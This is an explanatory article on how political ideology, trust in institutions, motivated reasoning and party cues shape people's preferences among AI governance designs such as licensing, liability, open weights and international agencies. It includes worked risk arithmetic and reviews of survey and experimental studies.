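# Political ideology and preferences for how AI is governed

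## What are the competing designs for governing AI?

AI governance is the laws, institutions and company practices that determine who may build advanced AI systems, on what conditions, and who can make them stop. Some proposals would have companies do little more than publish their safety plans. Others would send inspectors into data centres or put a government in charge of developing advanced AI. People who think AI is dangerous disagree about these proposals almost as much as everyone else does, and their disagreements often follow older ones about whether to trust governments, corporations or foreign powers.

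On 15 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist who once advised Donald Trump in the White House, spoke from the same stage in Washington. Barrett (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that both consider unchecked AI dangerous and think the federal government is moving too slowly. Both also attacked the power of the technology companies, but they proposed very different remedies. According to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the entire AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party, with no chips or other American technology reaching China, before turning to rules at home. The two proposals would be hard to pursue together,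 because the treaty requires China's cooperation and the quarantine treats China as a threat.

### What each design would do

Nearly all the designs concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are developed. Capability is hard to write into a statute because governments often learn what a system can do only after a company has trained it, as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Lawmakers therefore use computing power as a stand-in. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That is about five times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

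Computing power is a crude stand-in for capability. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that thresholds based on training cost were already proving fragile because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms broke the link between computing power and capability. This matters because a regulator can watch five or ten giant companies much more easily than a few thousand small ones.

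Under licensing, a developer must have government permission before training or releasing certain models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and describe three points at which a government could apply it: before training, before the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and before the company gives customers online access to a model that stays on its own machines. Their precedents are the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A reactor's builder needs a permit to construct it and a licence to run it. In Belfield's version, licensing would be introduced in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval.

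Licensing would give the regulator a veto, but it would also benefit licence-holders by keeping others out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. A former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission responded in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves and thought they had mostly enriched the incumbents. A government can also get much of the same control without a licensing law, by pressuring companies or by using powers that Congress granted for other purposes. This is usually called de facto licensing.

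Liability instead lets developers go ahead without permission and lets people harmed by the system sue afterwards, so the power lies with the courts. Much depends on whom they can sue. Buterin distinguishes between an AI's users, the firms that offer it as a service and the developers who build it. He would start by holding users liable, because they decide what the system does, but he admits that some could never pay for a catastrophe.

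Transparency rules are lighter still. SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose information about their safety practices, including written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The National Law Review reports that the law is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Latham & Watkins note that the law doesn't make developers liable when such harm occurs. Companies still make every decision about their models, but officials and the public know more about those decisions.

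Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Publishing them permanently gives those people control over how the model is used, but not over how it is made. Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any university group or start-up could raise, so the public gets open weights only when somebody very rich decides to release them. Open weights also make licensing harder to enforce. The Brookings essay compares them to pirate radio, citing an illegal station run from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

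A national AGI project is a state-led or state-funded programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines the extreme version, in which a government brings all such development into one project under its direct control. The government could do this without nationalising the companies. It could compel them to accept defence contracts and take up so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The executive branch of a single state would hold the power, and in the United States that means the president.

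A global AI agency is an international body with power to set standards for advanced AI, inspect it or restrict it. Belfield models his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. His agency would promote research, share benefits and check that each country's rules meet a common standard. Countries without certified rules would be barred from importing the most advanced chips. This would give power both to the agency and to the handful of countries whose firms dominate the chip supply chain. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Three weeks later, he, Geoffrey Hinton and 400 other scientists called for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua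 Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

States can also make a treaty without creating a large agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but says the political will for it does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but expressly does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force companies to be more open and would spread power across more firms and countries. Serious proposals often combine designs in this way.

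A shared laboratory is a jointly owned international institution that builds or studies advanced AI itself, whereas an agency would inspect the work of others. The usual precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists among the models that scholars draw on. Member states would share power in proportions they negotiated. Belfield's fourth proposal falls between a shared laboratory and a national project. The United States and its allies would run frontier training jointly with companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project belonging to one country or to Big Tech. But the United States would lead it, and agreements with adversaries would come in the last of its five phases, so China would probably see it as an American national project that includes allies.

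### State or market, national or international

Most of these designs differ in whether a public authority or a private firm makes the important decisions, and in whether authority extends beyond national borders. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) built a survey around these two questions and a third, whether safety or innovation should come first.

| | National | International |
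|---|---|---|
| State control | Licensing; national AGI project | Global AI agency; treaty; shared laboratory |
| Market control | Liability; transparency rules | Open weights; standards that companies agree among themselves |

Some of the entries fit the grid badly. Liability needs courts, which are part of the state, though the developer still decides whether to proceed. Open weights cross borders because nobody can stop them, rather than under any international authority. The grid also leaves out government below the national level, which matters a great deal in the United States. California and other states have passed their own AI laws, and there is an ongoing dispute over federal preemption, which means a national law or order overriding state laws on the same subject.

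A larger problem is that "market" can mean either a few dominant companies or many competing ones. For this reason, *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, uses two different axes: the strength of direct state control and the concentration of private power. It treats international harmonisation separately. Someone who distrusts only governments could accept weak state control and three giant firms, but someone who also distrusts corporations would want weak state control and many firms. Open weights appeal to the second person in a way that deregulation alone does not.

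A single scale running from more state control on the left to less on the right would miss important differences. Sanders and Bannon would both, oddly, fall on the left, and the scale would not show their actual disagreement, which is over China. A national AGI project and a global agency would also share a spot, though a nationalist may want the project precisely to avoid answering to the agency. Governments can fall in unexpected places on the scale too. CERRE finds that US federal policy under Trump, a Republican, has moved away from a market-driven approach and closer to China's model, with the state asserting influence over the whole chain of AI technology.

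Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. Left-right ideology did not shape preferences between the designs, but internationalists, who favour solving global problems together even at some cost to sovereignty, were keener on international AI rules. The ideology result pools all seven countries, and "left" means different things in China and Brazil, so the average could hide a real link within one country.

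Political figures from both camps have also supported the same proposal. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind it, listed signers including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Because the signers volunteered, the list doesn't show how common such views are in either camp.

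### Ideological priors

An ideological prior is a general belief about how far states, firms or international bodies can be trusted, which a person holds before considering AI in particular. Examples include the beliefs that regulators end up serving the companies they regulate and that no international body will ever bind a great power. Such priors are easy to confuse with other influences on people's policy preferences.

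Both major American parties include people who distrust federal agencies, and a party's supporters may adopt its position on AI because their leader announced it rather than because of their own beliefs about whom to trust.

Self-interest can also shape preferences for how AI is governed. A company that expects to receive a licence may favour licensing whatever its managers think of government. The interest can also be emotional. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He rightly calls this motivated reasoning, but his account does not involve a view about states or markets, so it would be a mistake to conclude that his politics kept him from seeing the danger.

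Lundgren and Tallberg's results help distinguish beliefs about AI risk from priors. People who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety over innovation, whereas internationalism was related to which level of government people wanted in charge. Roughly, it seems that fear of AI affects how strict people want the rules to be, while trust affects who they want to enforce them. This interpretation rests on a few subgroup comparisons and may prove wrong on closer study.

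If a person's priors are inferred from the policy they support, the claim that priors explain policy becomes circular. *Future trends global AI governance*, a discussion of where AI policy may be heading, gives another reason for care, observing that preferences about centralisation can swing back and forth over time and can stand in for other political disputes. A useful test needs a separate measure of what people trusted beforehand.

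Someone who firmly distrusts government regulators might respond in three ways to a serious argument that frontier models could help terrorists make biological weapons. They might come to trust regulators more, and we would then expect them to do so on other subjects too, such as medicines or nuclear power. They might distrust regulators as much as before, but decide the danger is large enough to put up with them here or look for a remedy that needs them less. Or they might sense that the argument leads to a licensing agency and therefore find the evidence about weapons unconvincing, though they might have readily accepted the same evidence if it had come with a different remedy.

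Buterin seems to have changed his preferred policy while still wanting to avoid giving central authorities more power. In an earlier essay, he offered no particular strategy for slowing down dangerous AI. Critics from the AI safety community replied that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which he called the most compelling argument against him. A year later he proposed liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. This would be an enormous intervention, but its design still reflects his distrust of central authority, since no single body could keep the chips running and consumer hardware would be exempt. He also doubts ordinary regulation partly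 because governments exempt their own militaries.

A sceptic could argue that Buterin may have found the warning easier to accept because he could see a remedy that suited him. His essay doesn't show whether this is true, because it presents the argument, the remedy and his outlook together. One would have to know how he would have judged the danger if a central licensing agency had been the only remedy.

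## How could a political outlook shape someone's view of AI policy?

To judge whether politics has distorted someone's view of AI risk, we need some idea of what a person with the same politics would think without the distortion. People who differ in their trust of institutions can disagree about licensing even if they all reason well. Researchers have also described ways that political outlook can bias opinion. People may fear a danger because doing so suits their group, doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy, or adopt whatever position their party takes. Most of the experiments on these biases deal with climate change, gun control or immigration, and most participants were American, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

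### A licensing decision in numbers

Suppose that without licensing, frontier AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that licensing would cut this probability by 40 per cent. Licensing would also add a probability q that whoever holds the licensing power abuses it, for instance by refusing licences to political opponents. If the two harms are equally bad, licensing is worth having whenever 0.4p is greater than q.

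Ruth and Colin both put p, the risk from AI, at 5 per cent, so both think licensing would remove two percentage points of risk. They differ only on q, the risk that licensing would add, and their estimates of it reflect their political ideologies. Ruth trusts the state and puts q at 0.5 per cent. She favours licensing because she expects it to lower total risk by 1.5 points. Colin puts q at 4 per cent and opposes licensing because he expects it to raise total risk by two points.

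Then Colin reads something that persuades him p is 12 per cent. Licensing would now remove 4.8 points of risk and add 4, so he switches sides, even though he trusts the state no more than before. His switching point is 10 per cent, since 40 per cent of 10 is 4.

Distrust can also affect other parts of the calculation. Someone who expects the companies to capture their regulator might think licensing would remove only 10 per cent of the risk. With q at 4 per cent, that person would oppose licensing until p passed 40 per cent. Someone who thinks voters could eventually remove an abusive government might count abuse as half as bad as a catastrophe, and would support licensing once p passed 5 per cent.

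The risk of abuse, q, may depend on the risk of catastrophe, p, because AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is also more useful to a government that wants to abuse it. Suppose Colin thinks q is always four-fifths of p, which still gives him 4 per cent when p is 5 per cent. Licensing then removes 0.4p and adds 0.8p. Since it adds more risk than it removes whatever the value of p, no evidence about the danger would persuade him to support it. Anyone who asked him only about p and licensing would think him dogmatic, although his reasoning is consistent.

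### Trusting different sources

Colin's p rose because he believed what he read, and whether he believed it depended on who wrote it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using new evidence, shows how much the source can matter. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a government safety institute warns that a catastrophe is coming, and two listeners both start with p at 5 per cent, or odds of 5 to 95. The first thinks the institute is four times as likely to issue such a warning if the danger is real, so the odds become 20 to 95 and p rises to about 17 per cent. The second suspects that the institute wants a bigger budget and would say much the same either way, so this listener thinks the warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real. The odds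 become 6 to 95, and p rises to just under 6 per cent. If both share Colin's original q of 4 per cent, the warning turns the first listener into a supporter of licensing and leaves the second opposed, though both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the institute.

When Republicans and Democrats draw different conclusions from the same evidence about climate change, researchers often attribute this to motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath objected to much of this research in 2019. They argued that people who want only to be right will also discount a source they consider unreliable, and can give the same survey answers as people who are defending a preferred conclusion.

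The objection is sound, though it partly raises another question, which is why people trust the sources they do. A listener has good reason to distrust the institute if its past warnings came to nothing. If the distrust began only last month, when the institute published something unwelcome, bias may already have shaped it. But marking a source down for disagreement can be sensible, because a source that keeps contradicting things a person has solid grounds to believe is probably less reliable.

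### Fearing what suits the group

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that there are always more hazards than a society can worry about, and that people choose among them partly to defend the way of life they prefer. Their cultural theory of risk sorts ways of life by how far rank and rules limit what a person may do ("grid") and how tightly the person belongs to a collective ("group"). Egalitarians readily see danger in large industries, because the blame then falls on concentrated wealth and power. Individualists tend to dismiss the same dangers, because taking them seriously would invite restrictions on markets.

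Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues turned these categories into two survey scales. They called their version cultural cognition, the idea that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues used both scales in a survey about AI, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). They describe individualists as believing that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society, and egalitarians as wanting more equality between groups defined by race, gender, wealth and political power. In their statistical model, they assumed that such values influence views of AI and never the reverse, reasoning that AI was too minor a topic to change anyone's values. That assumption was reasonable in the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT existed,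 but is less safe now.

On this theory, p and q should be linked. An egalitarian who is suspicious of corporations would put p high, since a catastrophe would be the fault of reckless companies, and q low. An individualist would put p low and q high. Ruth and Colin, who agree about p and differ only about q, should therefore be an unusual pair. But AI gives both groups reason for alarm, because giant firms build it, which should worry egalitarians, and governments can use it to watch their citizens, which should worry individualists. The theory can explain either group's fear after the fact, so it doesn't predict much.

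Kahan explains this kind of reasoning as identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on gun laws, so being wrong does that person little harm, but disagreeing with friends and neighbours can do a lot. Dismissing unwelcome evidence may therefore benefit the individual, even if it's bad for the country.

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test, an experiment with about 1,100 Americans. Some participants saw a table of results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because about three users improved for every one who got worse, compared with five to one among non-users. It is easy to conclude the opposite, because 223 is the biggest number. People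 who were good with numbers got the right answer far more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as crime rates in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In this version, accuracy depended on whether the correct answer suited the participant's politics, and the political gap was widest among the most numerate.

That last result has held up badly. If it were solid, it would be discouraging for anyone hoping to settle arguments about AI with better evidence, since the people best able to follow the evidence would be the most divided by it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four studies that did not find the effect, and a fifth, from 2023, that took account of criticisms of earlier replications and did not find it either. In one of the four, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Connor, Sullivan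 and colleagues gave 746 people a version about immigration policy. Answers leaned towards participants' values, but the numerate were no more polarised than anyone else.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, directly compared how people update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. They gave Americans imperfect but informative signals about politically charged factual questions and recorded their beliefs before and after. Participants who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the answer that Bayes' rule gives, and there was little sign that they used their ability to favour their own side.

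Defenders of the original finding have disputed some of the failed replications. A guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether one of these studies had really repeated the experiment, since its main purpose was to test a way of reducing bias. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain the other failures. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that people are sometimes less critical of numbers they like. This doesn't appear to be a failing of only one political side. A 2022 paper by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston found little evidence that either the left or the right was more biased, and Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues reached the same result when they re-ran its analysis.

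### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. It can happen without the influence of a cultural group. Suppose the evidence Colin reads should lead him to put the risk at 12 per cent, but he notices that any estimate above 10 would commit him to supporting a licensing agency. He finds reasons to doubt the evidence and settles on 6 per cent. Licensing would now remove only 2.4 points of risk and add 4, so he can keep opposing it in good conscience. Had the same evidence come with a remedy he could accept, such as liability, he would have said 12, although his estimate of the danger shouldn't depend on the proposed remedy.

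In a 2014 experiment, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay asked Republicans and Democrats to read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then to consider a proposed remedy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reported that 22 per cent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it was a free-market remedy such as green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

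Democrats may have found neither remedy threatening. Campbell and Kay also ran an experiment about violent home break-ins in which the remedy was either looser or tighter gun control. People with liberal views on guns played down the number of break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws. People on either side seem to play down a problem when they dislike the remedy, so a left-wing critic of the technology companies might have as much reason to resist a warning about AI when the proposed remedy is a military AGI project as a libertarian has when it is licensing.

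The 33-point gap is very large, but it comes from a small experiment. Campbell and Kay's samples ranged from 120 to 188 people, and even the largest, split by party and remedy, leaves at most a few dozen Republicans behind each percentage. The gap could also reflect reasonable distrust of the source. A reader who sees a temperature forecast alongside a carbon tax may infer that a campaigner wrote it, and may trust the forecast less for that reason.

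*Not My Pandemic* extended the idea to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the material they read emphasised government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the material emphasised market-oriented solutions. Only the conservative response is solution aversion in the strict sense, because the liberals changed their minds about a policy rather than about the risks of the disease.

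Larger studies give some reason to expect smaller effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested the ten most-cited ways of presenting climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats. None increased donations to environmental causes. This is evidence against the hope that describing a problem in the right political language will win over the other side. It is weaker evidence against solution aversion itself, because a short message may do little to change which remedy people expect to follow.

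Ordinary surveys measure beliefs and policy preferences at the same time, so they can't show which shapes the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change were more likely to support a climate policy, and that the link was somewhat steeper among Republicans than among Democrats. They pointed out that this is a correlation. People may oppose the policy because they doubt climate change, or they may doubt climate change because they dislike the policy. Any survey showing that people who worry less about AI also want less regulation has the same weakness.

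### Following the party

Some people may never estimate p or q, and may instead adopt a view because of a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leader stands. The effect of such cues is usually hard to study because leaders mostly say what their supporters already think. Donald Trump made it easier by taking both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some Americans about a liberal statement he had made and others about a conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow him whether his position was liberal or conservative, so their conservatism seems to have been partly a form of loyalty.

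People may follow a leader on issues they barely care about but keep their own views on the rest. Barber and Pope (2023) tested this in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* with 978 people and 20 issues. Several weeks before the main survey, they asked how much each person cared about each issue. In the main survey, they asked for each person's position and randomly varied whether each question mentioned a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one, or none. They scored answers from −1 for opposing the liberal position to +1 for supporting it.

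Hearing that Trump took the liberal side of an issue moved answers 0.32 in a liberal direction among Republicans who did not care about the issue at all, and 0.22, about a third less, among those who cared very much. When Trump took the conservative side, the shift was larger among those who cared very much (0.18) than among those who did not care at all (0.06, too small to distinguish from zero). Apparently, people who care about an issue are harder for a leader to move away from their side's usual position and easier to move towards it.

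The margins of error around these figures overlap, so the differences between them are less certain than the cue effect, which the second study reproduced. Barber and Pope also say they can't tell whether people were following their party or Trump personally, and no Democrat had contradicted himself often enough to provide a comparison.

These results suggest that cues could be especially powerful for AI. Caring about an issue makes supporters less willing to follow a leader only when the leader departs from the party's usual position, and neither American party has held a position on licensing or open weights for long. Supporters could therefore adopt whatever position the leader announces, whether or not they care about AI. This is an inference from other issues, and it may not hold as well in countries with many parties or with leaders who command less loyalty.

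Following a party's cues on AI can also be rational. A busy voter who has found the party's judgment reliable on taxes and schools might trust it on AI too, much as someone else trusts a safety institute.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap so much that a useful experiment has to change one factor and hold the others constant. The predictions below are for averages across many people and assume that the researcher has measured participants' values and trust beforehand.

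| Explanation | Same evidence, different remedy | Same proposal, different party behind it | Same warning, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating with differing trust | Estimate of the danger stays the same | Support changes only among people who rely on the party's judgment | Estimate moves more for sources the person already thought reliable |
| Cultural cognition | Estimate falls if the remedy threatens the group's way of life | Support changes if the party stands for the group | Estimate moves more for sources who share the person's values |
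| Solution aversion | Estimate falls when the remedy is unwelcome | Little change | Little change |
| Party cues | Little change | Support follows the party in either direction | Little change, unless the source is partisan |

The first column is the most useful for testing solution aversion, provided that participants know the remedy was chosen at random. Otherwise they may treat it as a clue to who is speaking. The last column separates cultural cognition from the Bayesian account only if the researcher can find sources whose values and track record give participants conflicting reasons to trust them, such as an expert with a good record whose politics they oppose. Such experts exist, but participants may doubt that they do.

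Surveys would help more if they asked about q. If they ask only about licensing, someone who thinks AI is harmless can give the same answer as someone who thinks AI is dangerous but the government is worse. With both estimates, a researcher can check whether people switch positions near the point their own estimates imply. Asking about regulators in other fields would also show whether someone like Colin had changed his politics too.

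Researchers usually can't run experiments on politicians and other public figures, so the best clue to why they changed position is the order of events. Someone who follows a party cue changes position soon after the leader does and gives reasons later, if at all, whereas someone persuaded by evidence should be able to point to it and should keep the new position when it becomes awkward for the party. Solution aversion would lead opponents of licensing to play down the danger of AI, so if someone admits that AI looks more dangerous than before and still opposes licensing, a high estimate of q is the likelier explanation.

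## Why do many libertarians and techno-optimists oppose licensing?

Libertarians want to confine the state to a few essential tasks. Techno-optimists think new technology is the main source of human welfare and want more of it sooner. The two groups overlap heavily in AI policy. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued against AI licensing since at least 2023. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is probably the best-known techno-optimist. His firm invests in start-ups, which licensing might shut out, so he has a financial as well as a philosophical interest in the question.

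Libertarian and techno-optimist opponents of licensing make five main arguments, often in the same essay. They usually spell out what they believe about the state but not what they assume about AI, so the right-hand column below is partly a reconstruction.

| Argument against licensing | Premise about the state | Premise about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators know too little | Officials can't gather knowledge scattered among firms and users | Mistakes will be small enough to learn from |
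| Incumbents capture licences | Regulators end up serving the firms they regulate | Newcomers add little danger |
| Enforcement needs surveillance | Governments misuse powers to monitor people | Many people will soon be able to train the models in question |
| Delay costs lives and growth | Approval is slow | Benefits will be large and catastrophe is unlikely |
| The state is the danger | Governments will abuse control of AI | AI makes such abuse much worse |

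### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) applies this argument to any centralised economic system: "The center, abstracted away from both the buyer and the seller, knows nothing." A licensing official would be in a similar position, having to judge a model before most of its users have used it.

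Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, focuses more on learning. He defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop AI without prior approval, against the precautionary principle, under which developers must satisfy a regulator first. He argues that companies learn by trial and error, so a regulator who forbids them from trying something also prevents them from learning from it. He cites historical work that blames regulation for stopping this kind of learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Lawmakers also make mistakes. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Thierer called Colorado's AI law a cautionary tale because the state rushed it through and then scrambled to repair it.

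There is good evidence that rules about AI go out of date quickly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

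Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a role for regulation. They think its main purpose, at least for now, is to help officials and the public find out how dangerous frontier AI is, so officials' ignorance is a reason to make companies disclose more. Hayek's argument is also weaker when the harm falls on third parties. A company can learn from prices what its customers will pay, but not what a cyberattack using its model would cost a hospital that never bought anything from it.

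If Thierer came to think catastrophe was likely, he could no longer rely on trial and error, since some errors would be too large to learn from. He could still argue that officials would approve dangerous models and refuse safe ones. In the earlier example of Ruth and Colin, such mistakes would lower the share of risk that licensing removes, perhaps to far below 40 per cent.

### Who benefits from a licence

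*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms economists borrow from American Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. Andreessen says the AI bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted the law to break up banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks are now much larger.

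The example is weaker than it looks, because the size of the banks shows that the law didn't shrink them, but not whether another financial crisis became less likely. A cartel of AI companies could likewise be unfair to its competitors and still be safer than an open race.

The suspicion also fits some people better than others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that researchers at the leading companies were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it absurd to race ahead at all costs, but a cynic could reply that OpenAI would surely get a licence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is harder to dismiss because he said he was leaving rather than take part in the race. Andreessen advises judging people who build AI by their actions rather than their words,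 and by that standard Coxon seems sincere, though he could still make insincere executives look more credible.

Lawmakers could try to write rules that exempt newcomers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, which would leave out nearly every start-up. This would make it easier for new companies to enter the market, though the covered companies could still influence their regulator.

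Andreessen accepts that bootleggers can exploit Baptists even when the Baptists are right, so his argument doesn't depend on AI being safe. But as in the earlier example, a high enough estimate of the danger could outweigh even severe regulatory capture.

### Watching the world's computers

A licensing authority has to find the people who train models without a licence. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer expects this to require "Orwellian" surveillance and doubts that China would follow the same rules.

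Thierer develops this point in his 2023 study, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that worldwide surveillance might be necessary if an invention made it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. Thierer objects that the same science can be used for good or harm, so the authorities would have to watch researchers constantly and judge every possible use of their work. This would scare some researchers away from protective technologies, while rogue states and criminals ignored the rules. He quotes Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*: "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk." When a reader pointed out that Bostrom agrees the danger of totalitarianism is enormous, Tabarrok admitted that some of his language had been sloppy, though he still thought Bostrom was wrong.

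Licensing frontier models would require much less than Bostrom's scheme, at least for now, because only five to ten American firms build them, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing could control any given AI capability for a few years at most. Training costs fall, and eventually too many people can afford to train such a model for anyone to police them. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold. In 2023, training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest rental price they found, that would cost roughly $800,000.

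A few years could be valuable if governments and companies used them to prepare. But the surveillance argument may get stronger for someone who thinks AI is dangerous. If a model that can help make a biological weapon costs $800,000 to train, the authorities must either watch a great many people or give up on controlling it. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer to this. They say strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

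### The price of waiting

Andreessen's manifesto says that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that slowing it down is therefore "a form of murder". Thierer focuses more on growth and competition with China. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that he was stunned by how quickly China had caught up in AI. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman objected to a proposed pause partly because of its economic cost, citing a forecast that building AI infrastructure would be worth $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

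Some rough arithmetic can test the claim about lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and licensing would delay it by a year. The delay would then result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Ruth and Colin thought licensing would lower it by two points, which would save 160 million lives on average, before subtracting any harm from abuse of the licensing power. Licensing would have to delay AI by almost 27 years to cancel out that benefit.

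A delay of twenty-seven years has a precedent in Andreessen's account of nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for preventing its large-scale use, and that has lasted longer. If licensing delayed AI for as long, the argument from delay would be strong even for someone who took the danger seriously. For shorter delays, the argument depends on catastrophe being very unlikely.

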